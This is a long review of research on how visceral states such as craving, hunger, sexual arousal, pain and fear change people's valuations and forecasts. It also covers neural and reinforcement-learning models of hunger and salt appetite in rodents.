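Konova and colleagues tested this with snacks rather than drugs. In their first experiment, 44 people who were not dieting and had not eaten for four hours bid for 15 snacks and drinks, with a budget of $5. Each person then spent three minutes with a Snickers bar, a bag of Cheetos or a can of Coke. They opened it, smelled it, imagined the taste and remembered the last time they had had one, but did not taste it. Their bids for that item rose by an average of $0.66, or 38%, and its median rank among the 15 went from eighth to fourth, a preference reversal across states.

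Konova and colleagues conclude that hunger does not explain the change, because it should have raised bids for all the food. Bids for the most similar other item rose by $0.26, but bids for the least similar one did not change reliably. Attention alone does not explain the change either, because spending the same three minutes with a less tempting food did not have this effect. Bids gradually fell during the session, at a rate that would have returned them to normal in about two hours.

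A second experiment, with 45 other people, offered between one and eight units of each snack. Bids for the craved snack tended to rise more when the quantity was larger, which counts against the idea that craving adds a fixed amount to a snack's value. The weight ω increased and α did not detectably change, as expected if craving multiplies the value. This would help to explain why people plan to eat more of a food they crave, and why they then eat more of it.

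### The same test with opioids

*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* (Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 29 people who were taking methadone, another substitute for heroin. Earlier studies had shown that people with a craving will pay more for the drug, but few had checked whether they would also pay more for everything else. Most of those few used money as the alternative, which raises the same problem as in Vermont.

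The researchers offered snacks and household goods rather than drugs. Each participant first rated 40 items on how desirable they were and how much they brought heroin and other drugs to mind. From these ratings, the researchers chose 12 items for each person so that the drug-related ones were, on the whole, as desirable as the others. Participants then bid up to $15 for one, three, five or eight units of each item, in one session shortly after taking methadone and in another about 24 hours after a dose. At the end of each session, the researchers drew one bid at random and carried it out.

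Patients generally bid less for drug-related goods, as one might expect of people trying to stay off heroin. When their craving was stronger, they bid more for these goods, but not for equally desirable goods unrelated to drugs. The increase was greater for larger quantities. Patients also tended to be in a worse mood when craving, but mood did not explain the pattern.

These results support selective multiplication, with two qualifications. First, the selectivity is only partial. In the main regression, moving from no craving to the top of the scale adds about $1.92 to a person's bid for the most drug-related item, but it also adds $0.71 for an item with no drug association. Second, the evidence for multiplication is only just statistically significant, with p-values of 0.04 for the larger effect at larger quantities and 0.048 for the change in ω. The conclusion that craving raises the value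 of drug-related goods more than that of other goods is better supported than the exact form of the increase.

Healthy people with a food craving were willing to pay more for craved foods that they generally liked, but among the patients the increase depended on an item's connection with drugs and not on how desirable they usually found it. Biernacki and colleagues suggest that craving in addiction may temporarily separate what people will pay for from what they find desirable. Since the items only reminded people of drugs, the experiment does not show whether the value of heroin itself changes in the same way.

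### When craving rises and the price does not

An experiment with beer gave a less favourable result. In *Effects of craving and DRD4 VNTR genotype on the relative value*, MacKillop, Menges and colleagues (2007) recruited 35 heavy drinkers and randomly assigned some of them to a small room decorated with beer posters and empty bottles. There they smelled a glass of their favourite beer while listening to a description of a drinking scene. The others had a similar session with neutral cues. Everyone then made nine choices between a sip of beer and sums from one cent to $5, and received whatever they had chosen.

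The beer room increased craving, but people who had been there valued a sip no more highly than people who had not. Across the whole sample, people who reported more craving did value the beer more highly. MacKillop and colleagues interpret their results as generally supporting Loewenstein's view that craving raises the value of a drug relative to other things.

The correlation is weaker evidence than that suggests, because someone who particularly enjoys beer may both crave it more and pay more for it, without the craving affecting the price. Random assignment avoids this problem, and the randomized comparison found no effect. With only 35 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not refute the other studies. It does show that researchers cannot assume that making people crave something will make them pay more for it.

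Differences between people may be part of the reason. *The role of affective learning biases in daily food behaviour* (2026) distinguishes people who come to value a food cue in itself from people who treat it mainly as a sign that food is coming. If drinkers differ in this way, a beer poster might affect some of them much more than others. According to the same paper, it is still unclear how food cravings arise and how they interact with eating. Other recent work has studied the causes of craving without measuring choices. For example, in *The effect of negative emotions on smoking craving*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 1,293 smokers in Sichuan questionnaires about their emotions, self-control and cravings. A sample of that size would be very useful for an experiment like Sayette's.

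### A mistake, or the price of relief?

A patient who gives up $75 for a dose may not be making a mistake. Withdrawal is unpleasant, and ending it may be worth $75 to him, just as a burger may be worth more to a hungry person. In that case, only the forecast of $35 would be wrong.

The smokers' prices fit this interpretation well. They could smoke five minutes later anyway, so they were asking for compensation for five more minutes of craving rather than for the loss of a cigarette, and they were in a good position to know how bad that craving felt. Their willingness to wait for money also fits Pickard's argument (*Mind & Language*, 2024) that craving is not an irresistible desire, although five minutes is a mild test.

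The $75 is harder to explain by the relief an extra dose would bring. Patients who were craving were about to receive their regular dose, so they would get most of the relief without the extra one. They may have expected a second dose to work better or last longer. Or craving may have multiplied the value they put on the drug, making more of it attractive regardless of how much good it would do. Researchers could ask patients a day later whether the extra dose had been worth the money, but the patients would then be judging their craving from a cold state.

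## Sexual arousal, pain and fear

Most of the evidence on sexual arousal comes from asking people what they would do, because no ethics board would let researchers arrange unprotected sex between strangers. Studies of craving can use real choices, such as paying smokers to wait for a cigarette. Experiments on pain and fear also have real stakes more often than those on arousal, though few fear experiments ask participants to make predictions.

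### What aroused men said they would do

*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reports the best-known experiment, in which 35 male students at Berkeley borrowed laptops and answered questions about sex in their own homes. In some sessions the men were in their ordinary state. In others they looked at erotic photographs and masturbated, and the computer accepted an answer only while a man rated his arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Twenty-four of the men answered in both states, at least a day apart, so the researchers could compare each man's answers in the two states.

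The answers ran from 0 (no) through 50 (possibly) to 100 (yes). These are the averages for some of the questions:

| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use a condom even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Does a condom decrease sexual pleasure? | 66 | 78 |
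| Does a condom interfere with spontaneity? | 58 | 73 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws first? | 92 | 92 |
| Can a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

The men's answers about condoms changed although their knowledge of the risks did not, which suggests that arousal affected how much they cared about pleasure and safety rather than what they believed. In the u(c,s) notation, they assigned a different value to the same facts.

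Five other questions were about how far a man would go to get sex. The tactics included taking a date to a fancy restaurant, lying about being in love, persisting after she had said no, and slipping her a drug. The average answer across the five questions rose from 31 to 51, and the average for persisting after a refusal rose from 20 to 45.

The men only stated their intentions, and nobody observed what they did. Ariely and Loewenstein considered whether arousal had just made the men more willing to admit to things. They argue that if so, embarrassing answers would have shifted more than innocuous ones, but the shifts were fairly similar.

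The questions also mix a state effect with an empathy gap. Some are about how a man feels at the moment, such as whether a woman is sexy when she is sweating, and a change in those answers is a state effect. The first two condom questions are about a future encounter in which he would presumably be aroused, whatever his state today. If he could foresee what arousal does to him, he would give the same answer whether or not he was aroused when answering. The differences of 19 and 26 points are therefore evidence of an empathy gap, like the left-hand column of the Amsterdam snack table.

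The results do not show whether the men predicted their behaviour better when aroused or when unaroused. Ariely and Loewenstein reasonably suspect that the aroused predictions were better. But a man alone with a laptop has no partner to insist on a condom and no infection to worry about, so he could also have exaggerated what he would do when he answered aroused.

Twelve of the men answered first when calm, then when aroused, then when calm again a day or more later. Their second set of calm answers was statistically indistinguishable from the first, so there is no sign that the aroused session taught them how they would feel when aroused. However, twelve people are too few to rule out a modest amount of learning.

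### Arousal, or a harder task?

The two kinds of session differed in more than arousal. Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, point out that the calm men only had to move a slider, while the aroused men had to keep switching between photographs, an arousal scale and the questions while masturbating, with no experimenter present to check on them. This leaves two other explanations for the results. The effort of the task, or the arousal itself, might have made the men less inhibited about everything, not only sex. Or they might have stopped reading the questions properly and clicked more or less at random.

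On the questions where Ariely and Loewenstein expected arousal to raise the answers, the average rose from 36 to 53. Some careless clicking would produce the same rise, because random clicks average about 50.

However, careless clicking is unlikely to fully explain the original results, because it would pull every answer towards the midpoint of 50, and several answers moved away from it. The two answers about the drawbacks of condoms began above 50 and rose by 12 and 15 points. Willingness to take a date to a fancy restaurant in the hope of sex rose from 55 to 70. Carelessness could still account for part of the fall from 88 to 69 on always using a condom.

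To test both explanations, Imhoff and Schmidt compared sexual questions with non-sexual ones about things people usually avoid because of what others might think. In a pilot study, they asked 101 people to answer as though they hardly cared about other people's opinions. Answers rose by 6 points on the sexual questions and 7 on the others. So if arousal removes inhibitions in general, it should raise answers to both sets of questions.

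In the main experiments, all participants did the same task in a laboratory. In the first, 84 male and female students listened to either an erotic story or one about someone's experiences with cats. In the second, 86 students heard either erotic or neutral stories, all about people, and the researchers mixed sexual and non-sexual questions in random order. In both experiments, students who had heard erotic stories gave less inhibited answers to the sexual questions, but their answers to the non-sexual questions did not detectably change. The effects on the sexual questions were 0.94 standard deviations for men and 0.51 for women in the first experiment, and 0.48 for men and 0.67 for women in the second.

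This resembles the result for hunger, which changes food choices much more clearly than choices about money. It is also hard to explain by a tiring task or careless answers. (It does not settle whether there is a separate sex drive, since a single utility function could also give arousal an influence only on sexual options.)

The result is weaker than it looks, because Imhoff and Schmidt excluded students who heard the erotic stories without becoming aroused and students who reported arousal after the neutral ones. They dropped 16 people from the first experiment and 19 from the second. The remaining groups are no longer strictly random, and people who are easily aroused by a story may also be more adventurous to begin with. With everyone included, the effect on sexual answers is still significant in the first experiment but not in the second (p = 0.11).

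The non-sexual questions in the first experiment were also a rather unreliable measure, so a small effect on them would have been easy to miss. There is therefore decent evidence that arousal affects answers to sexual questions more than answers to other questions, but it does not rule out some general loss of inhibition.

### Later experiments on arousal

Imhoff and Schmidt had left out the questions that were explicitly about date rape. Crosby, Buss and colleagues (*Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, 2021) asked 70 men and 70 women slightly modified versions of all five questions about getting sex. Half had just watched six minutes of a couple having sex, and the other half nature footage. The erotic film did not raise the answers. Its estimated effect was a fall of about 3 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2. The effect did not appear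 to differ between men and women.

Crosby and colleagues suggest that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. This explanation is not very convincing for these five questions, because the interval excludes any rise close to the 20 points found in 2006. They also suggest that the film was not arousing enough. Viewers rated their arousal at 3.6 out of 7 on average, well below the level that Ariely and Loewenstein required. They may be right, but Imhoff and Schmidt's students averaged only 32 out of 100 in the first experiment and still answered the sexual questions differently.

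Among people who watched the erotic film, those who were more aroused did give more coercive answers. As with the drinkers who craved beer and valued it highly, this could reflect differences between people rather than an effect of their state. Someone who responds strongly to pornography may be more willing to pursue sex even when calm.

The evidence on unprotected sex is also mixed. In Skakoon-Sparling and colleagues' *The Impact of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Risk-Taking and Decision-Making* (2016), men and women who watched pornographic clips reported stronger intentions to have unprotected sex in imagined romantic encounters. But The Psychologist reports that the researchers had again dropped viewers who were not aroused enough and control participants who were too aroused, which left 80 women and 33 men.

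Wolfs, Bos and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Alcohol and Sexual Arousal on Explicit and Implicit Condom Attitudes*, tested 30 men with and without alcohol, after an erotic film and a neutral one. Alcohol and arousal each affected performance on a memory task. They had no significant interaction in the men's intentions to use a condom, so there was no sign that arousal affects those intentions more when a man has been drinking. In *Behavioral intention to have risky sex in young men and women* (2020), men's arousal during a sexual clip was unrelated to their intention to have sex in one of two risky scenarios, whether the researchers measured arousal physically or asked the men about it.

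*Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, falls between these results. It used explicit videos and imagined romantic scenarios, with clips that provoked anger or amusement as further comparisons. Sexual arousal affected decisions, but less than in the 2006 study. Participants' self-reported arousal did not match the physical measurements, which is a problem for any study that excludes people based on self-reports.

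The results are more consistent when researchers ask men what they want now. *In the Heat of the Short-Term Moment* (Wisman and Thomas, 2023) reports four online experiments in which a total of 558 men looked at either sexual pictures or pictures of birds or extreme sports. Sexual pictures increased interest in casual sex in all four, with no participants excluded from the analysis. In one experiment, 53% of the men who had seen sexual pictures said they would prefer a one-night stand to a serious relationship, compared with 38% of the others. That would mean arousal reversed the preference of about one man in seven. The difference was barely significant on a one-sided test, but the evidence from other measures of interest in casual sex was stronger.

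These findings concern the effects of arousal itself, not people's forecasts of those effects. It is fairly well established that arousal makes men say they are more interested in casual sex, but less clear that it changes what they expect to do about condoms. The claim that it makes them more willing to coerce someone rests mainly on data from 24 students in 2006, and the randomized comparison with 140 people did not support it.

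### Arousal and money

Ariely and Loewenstein also asked their students about imaginary sums of money, and reported in a footnote that aroused men tended to be more impatient and more willing to take risks. In a later test with real payments, *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) showed 144 men either explicit sexual images or pictures of things like office supplies, one before each of 80 decisions. At the end, they paid each man according to his choice in one randomly drawn decision.

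| Choice | Neutral images | Sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sum in the choice between payment now and in a week | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Healthier of two snacks | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Option with the higher average payoff, when gambling for gains | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| Option with the higher average payoff, when gambling to avoid losses | 48.1% | 48.4% |

Only the third row shows much of a difference (p = 0.058). Because the gamble nearly always had the higher average payoff, this difference means that men who saw sexual images were somewhat more willing to take a risk for gains. They were also slightly worse at estimating a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number. Their patience did not change, although Jahedi and colleagues cite three earlier papers in which sexual pictures made men much more impatient.

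The images produced only moderate arousal, averaging 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even so, the pattern fits what March and colleagues found with hunger and coupons. A state that changes how much people want one kind of thing seems to have small and unreliable effects on their choices about money. However, according to Crosby and colleagues' summary of research by Skakoon-Sparling and colleagues, aroused men and women took more risks at blackjack.

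### Pain: childbirth and ice water

Unlike the arousal experiments, Jay Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 study of childbirth examined a real decision made in the hot state. He asked women about anaesthesia roughly a month before they gave birth, during labour, and a month afterwards. The women preferred to avoid anaesthesia before labour and in early labour, but not in active labour. A month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid it.

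*Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) describes the study's participants as women who had given birth before. Many of them should have known what to expect, so ignorance of labour is not a good explanation of the reversal.

Still, a woman who changes her mind may have foreseen the pain accurately and hoped to hold out. She may also learn during labour that it is going slowly or that the pain is worse than last time, either of which is a good reason to revise her plan. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to ask women beforehand what they expected to request as well as what they wanted.

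Read and Loewenstein tested forecasts of pain more directly, with 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most held one hand in ice water at about 2°C for 30 seconds while turning a nut on a bolt. The other 14 only saw the bucket and heard what the task involved. Everyone then considered 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 to put a hand in the water for one to nine minutes. They knew that the researchers would draw one of the offers a week later and hold them to their answers, although everyone got a chance to change their answers first.

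People who had felt the water accepted 4.2 of the 15 offers on average. People who had only seen it accepted 9.9.

The two groups nevertheless rated the pain almost the same. On a seven-point scale of intensity, people who had felt the water gave an average rating of 2.8, and people who were guessing gave 3.1. Their ratings of distress were similarly close. Those who had only seen the bucket seem to have known that ice water hurts without appreciating how much they would want to avoid it. A questionnaire about expected pain would not have revealed this mistake, which is a reason for caution about any study of empathy gaps that relies on ratings.

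However, the comparison between 9.9 and 4.2 involves a difference in knowledge as well as a difference between cold and hot states, because people who had put a hand in the water had learned what it was like. Someone who has never tried it may reasonably guess that the first minute is unpleasant and the rest is bearable, which is a mistake about ice water rather than about themselves.

A cleaner comparison is among people who had all felt the water. Half of them considered the offers straight away and half considered them a week later, so both had the same experience to draw on. The researchers had also told some participants that the experiment was about manual dexterity, to distract them from the pain, and told the others to expect a study of how people perceive cold. These are the average numbers of offers they accepted:

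| | Straight after the ice water | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| **Distracted from the pain** | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| **Attending to the pain** | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Distracted participants became about twice as willing to face the ice water after a week, a statistically significant difference. Participants who had attended to the pain did not become more willing. Read and Loewenstein had predicted this pattern from a theory about what people remember of pain. The result means that a week in a cold state is not enough on its own to produce an empathy gap, even with something as unpleasant as ice water. The comparison among distracted participants involved only 37 people, and none had a hand in the water when choosing, so "hot" here means just after the pain.

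Everyone reconsidered the offers a week after first answering, just before the draw, and most groups accepted slightly fewer. Read and Loewenstein attribute this to the pain now being immediate, much as people in Amsterdam took more chocolate when they could have it immediately.

Pain also affects choices that have nothing to do with relieving it. In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017), 107 people chose between sums of money, and the researchers applied painful heat to the forearm during some of the choices. Pain made people more impatient, and more willing to gamble for gains but not to avoid equivalent losses. The researchers suggest that people in pain want a reward quickly to make up for how bad they feel. If so, pain changes how much people value money, even when the money can't buy relief.

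### Fear of an audience

People who agree months ahead to give a speech often regret it on the day. Leaf Van Boven, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this kind of mistake in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (2012). In three experiments, they offered people money to perform something embarrassing in front of others. People were more willing when the performance was hypothetical or some way off than when they were about to do it, and some who had agreed in advance withdrew.

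This result alone could again reflect impatience, if people give the embarrassment full weight only when it is imminent. Van Boven and colleagues therefore changed people's emotions while keeping the performance equally distant. People who had just been made afraid were less willing to sign up for it. This is what one would expect if people find stage fright hard to imagine when calm and easier to imagine when slightly afraid.

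Making people angry had a similar effect, even though anger gives a person no direct experience of stage fright. Perhaps any unpleasant feeling makes an awkward evening sound worse. Exercise, which tends to reduce anxiety, made people more willing. The results support the idea that present emotions influence forecasts, but they don't show that a person has to feel fear in particular to predict it correctly.

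Unlike in studies of sexual arousal, the researchers could wait and see what people did. If someone said she would perform for a few dollars and then refused when called on, they could see that her forecast was wrong.

### Fear and financial risk

Experiments on fear and investment test only whether fear makes people more cautious with money. The participants don't predict how a different state would affect them, so even a solid result would show an effect of fear but not an empathy gap.

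In *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (2018), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales used repeated surveys of an Italian bank's clients and found that the clients had become substantially more averse to risk after the 2008 financial crisis. Financial losses or gloomier expectations could explain this without fear. To test whether fear alone could have this effect, the researchers showed part of a horror film to some participants in a laboratory experiment, then measured the certain sum that each person considered as good as a gamble. That sum was 27% lower among people who had watched the film.

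The film cannot have made anyone poorer or taught them anything about the stock market, so the more ordinary explanations for their caution don't apply. The experiment shows that watching something horrible can make people cautious. Fear is the most natural explanation, but horror films also cause disgust and leave many people in a bad mood, which could also have contributed.

In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (2015), Alain Cohn, Jan Engelmann, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal asked some financial professionals to think about a booming stock market and others about a crash, then gave them real money to invest. Those who had thought about a crash were more fearful and put less into the risky asset, although the investment was unrelated to the imaginary market. In a second experiment, people threatened with a painful electric shock invested less than people threatened with a mild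 one.

Later attempts to replicate the market result have mostly failed. Christian König-Kersting and Stefan Trautmann repeated the test with students in *Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (2018) and found no such effect. Despoina Alempaki, Chris Starmer and Fabio Tufano report a series of experiments with more than 1,900 people in *On the Priming of Risk Preferences* (2019). They found no systematic effect of the scenarios on risk-taking and little support for fear as the explanation, although people in a better mood did take more risks.

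A crash may mean more to a trader than to a student, which would explain why the original result appeared only among professionals. But the result would then apply much less widely, because the claim would no longer be about what fear does to people in general. The replications don't challenge the results from the horror film and the electric shocks, which frightened people directly instead of having them imagine a bad year for shares.

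Pain made people more willing to gamble for gains, and sexual images may have done the same. If fear does make people cautious, strong visceral factors do not all affect financial choices in the same way, and "hot" is a poor description of a person's attitude to risk unless the state is also named.

### Which results to rely on

The following order, from strongest to weakest, takes account of how real the stakes were, how many people took part and what happened when others tried something similar. It includes hunger and craving for comparison:

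| Finding | Stakes | People | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misjudge how much they will want food | Real food | 200 in Amsterdam, 98 in Spain | Fisher and Rangel also found gaps in both directions |
| People misjudge what they will accept to avoid pain | Real ice water and money | 82 | The childbirth study is consistent with it |
| People misjudge how much they will want a drug | Real doses and real waits | 13 patients, 98 smokers | Similar results with two different drugs |
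| People overestimate their courage in front of an audience | Real offers as well as hypothetical ones | Three experiments | Emotion changed forecasts, but not only fear did |
| Arousal increases men's interest in casual sex | Stated preferences | 558 | Four experiments by the same team agree |
| Fear makes people financially cautious | Real money in the professionals' experiment | More than 1,900 in the largest replication | The market scenarios failed to replicate; films and shocks remain |
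| Arousal changes intentions about condoms and coercion | Stated intentions | 24 compared across states, then samples of up to 140 | Mixed for condoms, negative for coercion |

The second and third rows could be swapped, because the drug experiments used states that people actually live with, whereas few people ever need to know how long they could keep a hand in ice water. The ice water row comes first because more people took part than in the heroin study, and because people who aren't trying to give up a drug have less reason to understate their price.

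The most famous numbers in the table, in the last row, come from the strongest arousal that any of these experiments produced. The failures with milder films therefore do not show that those numbers were wrong, but they do mean that the 26-point drop in willingness to use a condom is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary arousal. Nobody has yet compared that drop with the men's later behavior.

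## How a bodily state changes the value of an option

Hungry people bid more for food, and people with a craving put a higher price on the drug they crave, but researchers can't tell from the price how the state raised it. Hunger might make food more valuable because food now reduces a need. It might multiply the attraction of anything a person associates with food. It might also weaken the person's other needs, so that they choose food because the alternatives have become less attractive. More than one of these could be true. Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice, because researchers can artificially make an animal hungry and record its brain activity while it chooses.

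### Food as the reduction of a need

The leading theory of motivation in the psychology of the 1940s and 1950s was Clark Hull's idea that animals repeat whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined this idea with reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. That theory normally takes the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin calculate them from the state of the body:

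1. The body has a level, h, of something it regulates, such as glucose or water, and a set point, h*, that it tends to keep.
2. The drive, D, is the distance between the level and the set point.
3. The reward from an outcome is the fall in that distance: D before minus D after.

"Drive" here just means a number that measures the need, not a separate process that pushes the animal towards food. For a worked example, let D be the squared distance, (h* − h)², with a set point of 10, and let a meal add 3 units:

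| Level before the meal | Level after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | +27 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The animal should eat the meal at level 4 and leave it at level 9. Its preference reverses between the two states, but the formula is the same in both rows. In the u(c,s) notation, c is the meal and s is the level.

Under the squared-distance rule, a meal can also be too large. From level 4, a meal of 6 units earns 36, the most any meal can, and a meal of 12 units earns nothing because it leaves the animal as far above its target as it started below it. Some older models multiply the amount of food by the level of need, so a bigger meal is always better. The two approaches give nearly the same answer for small amounts, so the human evidence that craving multiplies the value of a snack is compatible with both.

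The same curve makes the animal cautious. A guaranteed meal of 3 units is worth 27 to it, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth only 18.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal gives later rewards less weight, maximizing this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time. Without that condition, a period of starvation would not reduce the animal's total reward, because it would lose 28 points falling from level 4 to level 2 and earn exactly 28 eating back up to level 4. When later rewards count for less, the loss outweighs the recovery, so the animal has a reason to avoid starving.

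An animal can also learn to act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but when researchers gave animals a distinctive cue before each daily injection, the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals also learn to warm up at the cue, because warming up early reduces the total distance from the set point. Nothing in the model makes a fed animal misjudge how much it will want food later, so the formula alone produces a state effect but no hot-cold empathy gap.

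### Taste as an estimate

Food is rewarding well before the body has digested it. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce their need, and that this estimate determines the reward.

An older experiment on thirst supports them. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The researchers then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water into the mouths of one group and into the stomachs of another. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key. When the researchers delivered water by both routes, the animals stopped working for it after the same total amount, however it had reached them. Water in the stomach therefore ended their thirst but did not teach them to peck. The same reasoning explains why animals work for saccharin, which tastes as though it contains energy but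 does not.

People who have just had a full lunch will still accept a chocolate bar. This is a harder problem for the basic formula, which predicts that a person at the set point will turn it down. Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a bonus for very tasty food that does not depend on need. With a bonus of 5, the meal at level 9 is worth +2 instead of −3, so the animal eats it and its level settles above the set point. This is a reasonable description of overeating, but it gives food a value apart from any need. And if researchers can add a bonus whenever an animal eats too much, overeating can no longer count as evidence against the theory.

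### Multiplying the pull of a cue

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, separates "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or of a cue that reminds an animal of it. He calls this pull incentive salience. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he traces the idea to two earlier psychologists, Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. Toates added that this attraction depends on the animal's current state, just as food is more pleasant to someone who is hungry and warmth to someone who is cold.

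In ordinary reinforcement learning, a cue has a stored value that an animal builds up from past rewards and can revise only through new experience. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a state factor, kappa (κ), that changes the effect of the stored value without changing the value itself. They offer two versions:

- **Multiplying:** wanting = κ × learned value
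- **Adding:** wanting = learned value + log κ

When κ is 1, the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, and both versions leave the learned value unchanged. Appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so hunger can increase the pull of a cue for food without affecting a cue for water.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant an unpleasantly salty solution was about to enter their mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. They then depleted the rats of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached it and gnawed it. The animals had not tasted salt since the change and had only ever found the solution disgusting, so they could not have learned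 the lever's new value from experience.

Only the adding version can explain this. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a cue for intense salt has a learned value of about −1.3. If κ rises to 5, multiplying gives −6.5, which would make the lever more repulsive. Adding the natural logarithm of 5 gives about +0.3, which makes it mildly attractive. They considered letting κ turn negative instead, but this would also reverse the order of preference among several salt solutions, and in real reversals the best solution often stays the best.

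The theory's two versions make it more flexible than it should be. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a state makes something more or less attractive, and addition when it turns something repulsive into something attractive, so the choice of formula depends on a result that the formula ought to predict. The salt experiment is strong evidence that a state can immediately change the effect of past learning, but much weaker evidence for either equation.

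An earlier experiment helps rule out the possibility that sodium depletion just makes rats more excitable. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned to associate one tone with a solution three times as salty as seawater, a second with sugar and a third with nothing. The researchers recorded the firing of neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on signals about reward. Before depletion, only the tone for sugar produced much firing. Afterwards, the tone for salt produced at least as much as the tone for sugar, while the responses to the other two tones did not increase.

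### Can a need explain the salt reversal?

The homeostatic model can also explain why the rats gnawed the lever, if the lever makes a rat expect salt and the rat then values salt according to how much sodium it currently lacks. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to salt appetite in this way. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory by proposing how the brain adjusts learned values to the state of the body.

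This explanation assumes that the rat predicts the particular outcome, salt, instead of remembering only that the lever was bad. It also assumes that the rat is born knowing that a salty taste will repair a deficiency it has never had. Both assumptions are plausible, and Keramati and Gutkin allow for taste estimates that come from evolution.

Other findings are easier to explain with one theory than with the other. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an animal waiting for its alcohol injection still has a normal temperature when the cue appears. Since κ depends on the present state, they argue, it can't explain why the animal starts warming up before the injection.

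Amphetamine causes the opposite difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that heard one tone, then a second, and then received sugar. The first tone was the most informative, since it predicted everything that followed, and the sugar gave the most pleasure. But the rats searched the sugar dish most during the second tone, and amphetamine, or lasting changes from earlier heavy doses, mainly increased the brain's response to that tone. The drug did not make the rats need sugar, yet it strengthened the signal most closely tied to seeking it, which a formula based only on needs does not obviously explain.

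Berridge's theory links wanting to dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons release when an animal meets a reward or a cue for one. The salt evidence fits this part of the theory less well. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to the theory, and found no effect on salt appetite, although this did affect how much water the animals drank. Drinking salt water is a different act from approaching a lever, so the result does not refute Robinson and Berridge, but it suggests that dopamine in this region is not necessary for every kind of wanting.

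### Switching on hunger in a mouse

A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, becomes active when a mouse goes without food. Biologists call them AgRP neurons, after a protein the cells produce. Researchers can genetically alter these cells so that light or an otherwise harmless drug activates them. When the cells are activated this way, a mouse that has just eaten its fill starts eating again.

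These cells fit the idea that reward is the end of something unpleasant. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* reports that mice avoided having the cells switched on, and came to prefer flavours and places they associated with having them switched off. Mice also learned to avoid whatever accompanied the activation of cells that promote thirst. Both results match Loewenstein's first mark of a visceral factor, that it feels good or bad in itself.

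But the activity of the hunger cells drops as soon as a hungry mouse detects food, before the mouse has gained any energy, so it does not simply track the need for food. The mouse still eats, and *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers an explanation by showing that briefly stimulating the cells before food arrives is enough to drive feeding that continues after the stimulation has stopped.

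Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that activating hunger cells in mice roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals reaching dopamine neurons. Average dopamine levels did not rise when there was nothing to eat, but the mice released much more dopamine when food appeared. The dopamine response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest on the first day and much larger once the mice had tried it.

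This looks like multiplication, because if hunger multiplies a learned value, it should have little effect on a food the animal knows nothing about and a growing effect as the animal learns. However, mice are also wary of new foods, which could have reduced the response on the first day.

Another of the team's results is some evidence against the theory of incentive salience. When they silenced dopamine neurons each time a mouse approached food, the mouse ate less but approached the food just as often. If dopamine provides the pull towards food, the mouse should have approached less often. But the silencing began only after the mouse had started its approach, which weakens this evidence.

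### Two needs, one set of dopamine neurons

Hunger and thirst begin in different cells. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the brain also values food and water separately. They taught 11 mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. After a night without food, the mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials. After a night without water, they completed 28% of the food trials and 70% of the water trials.

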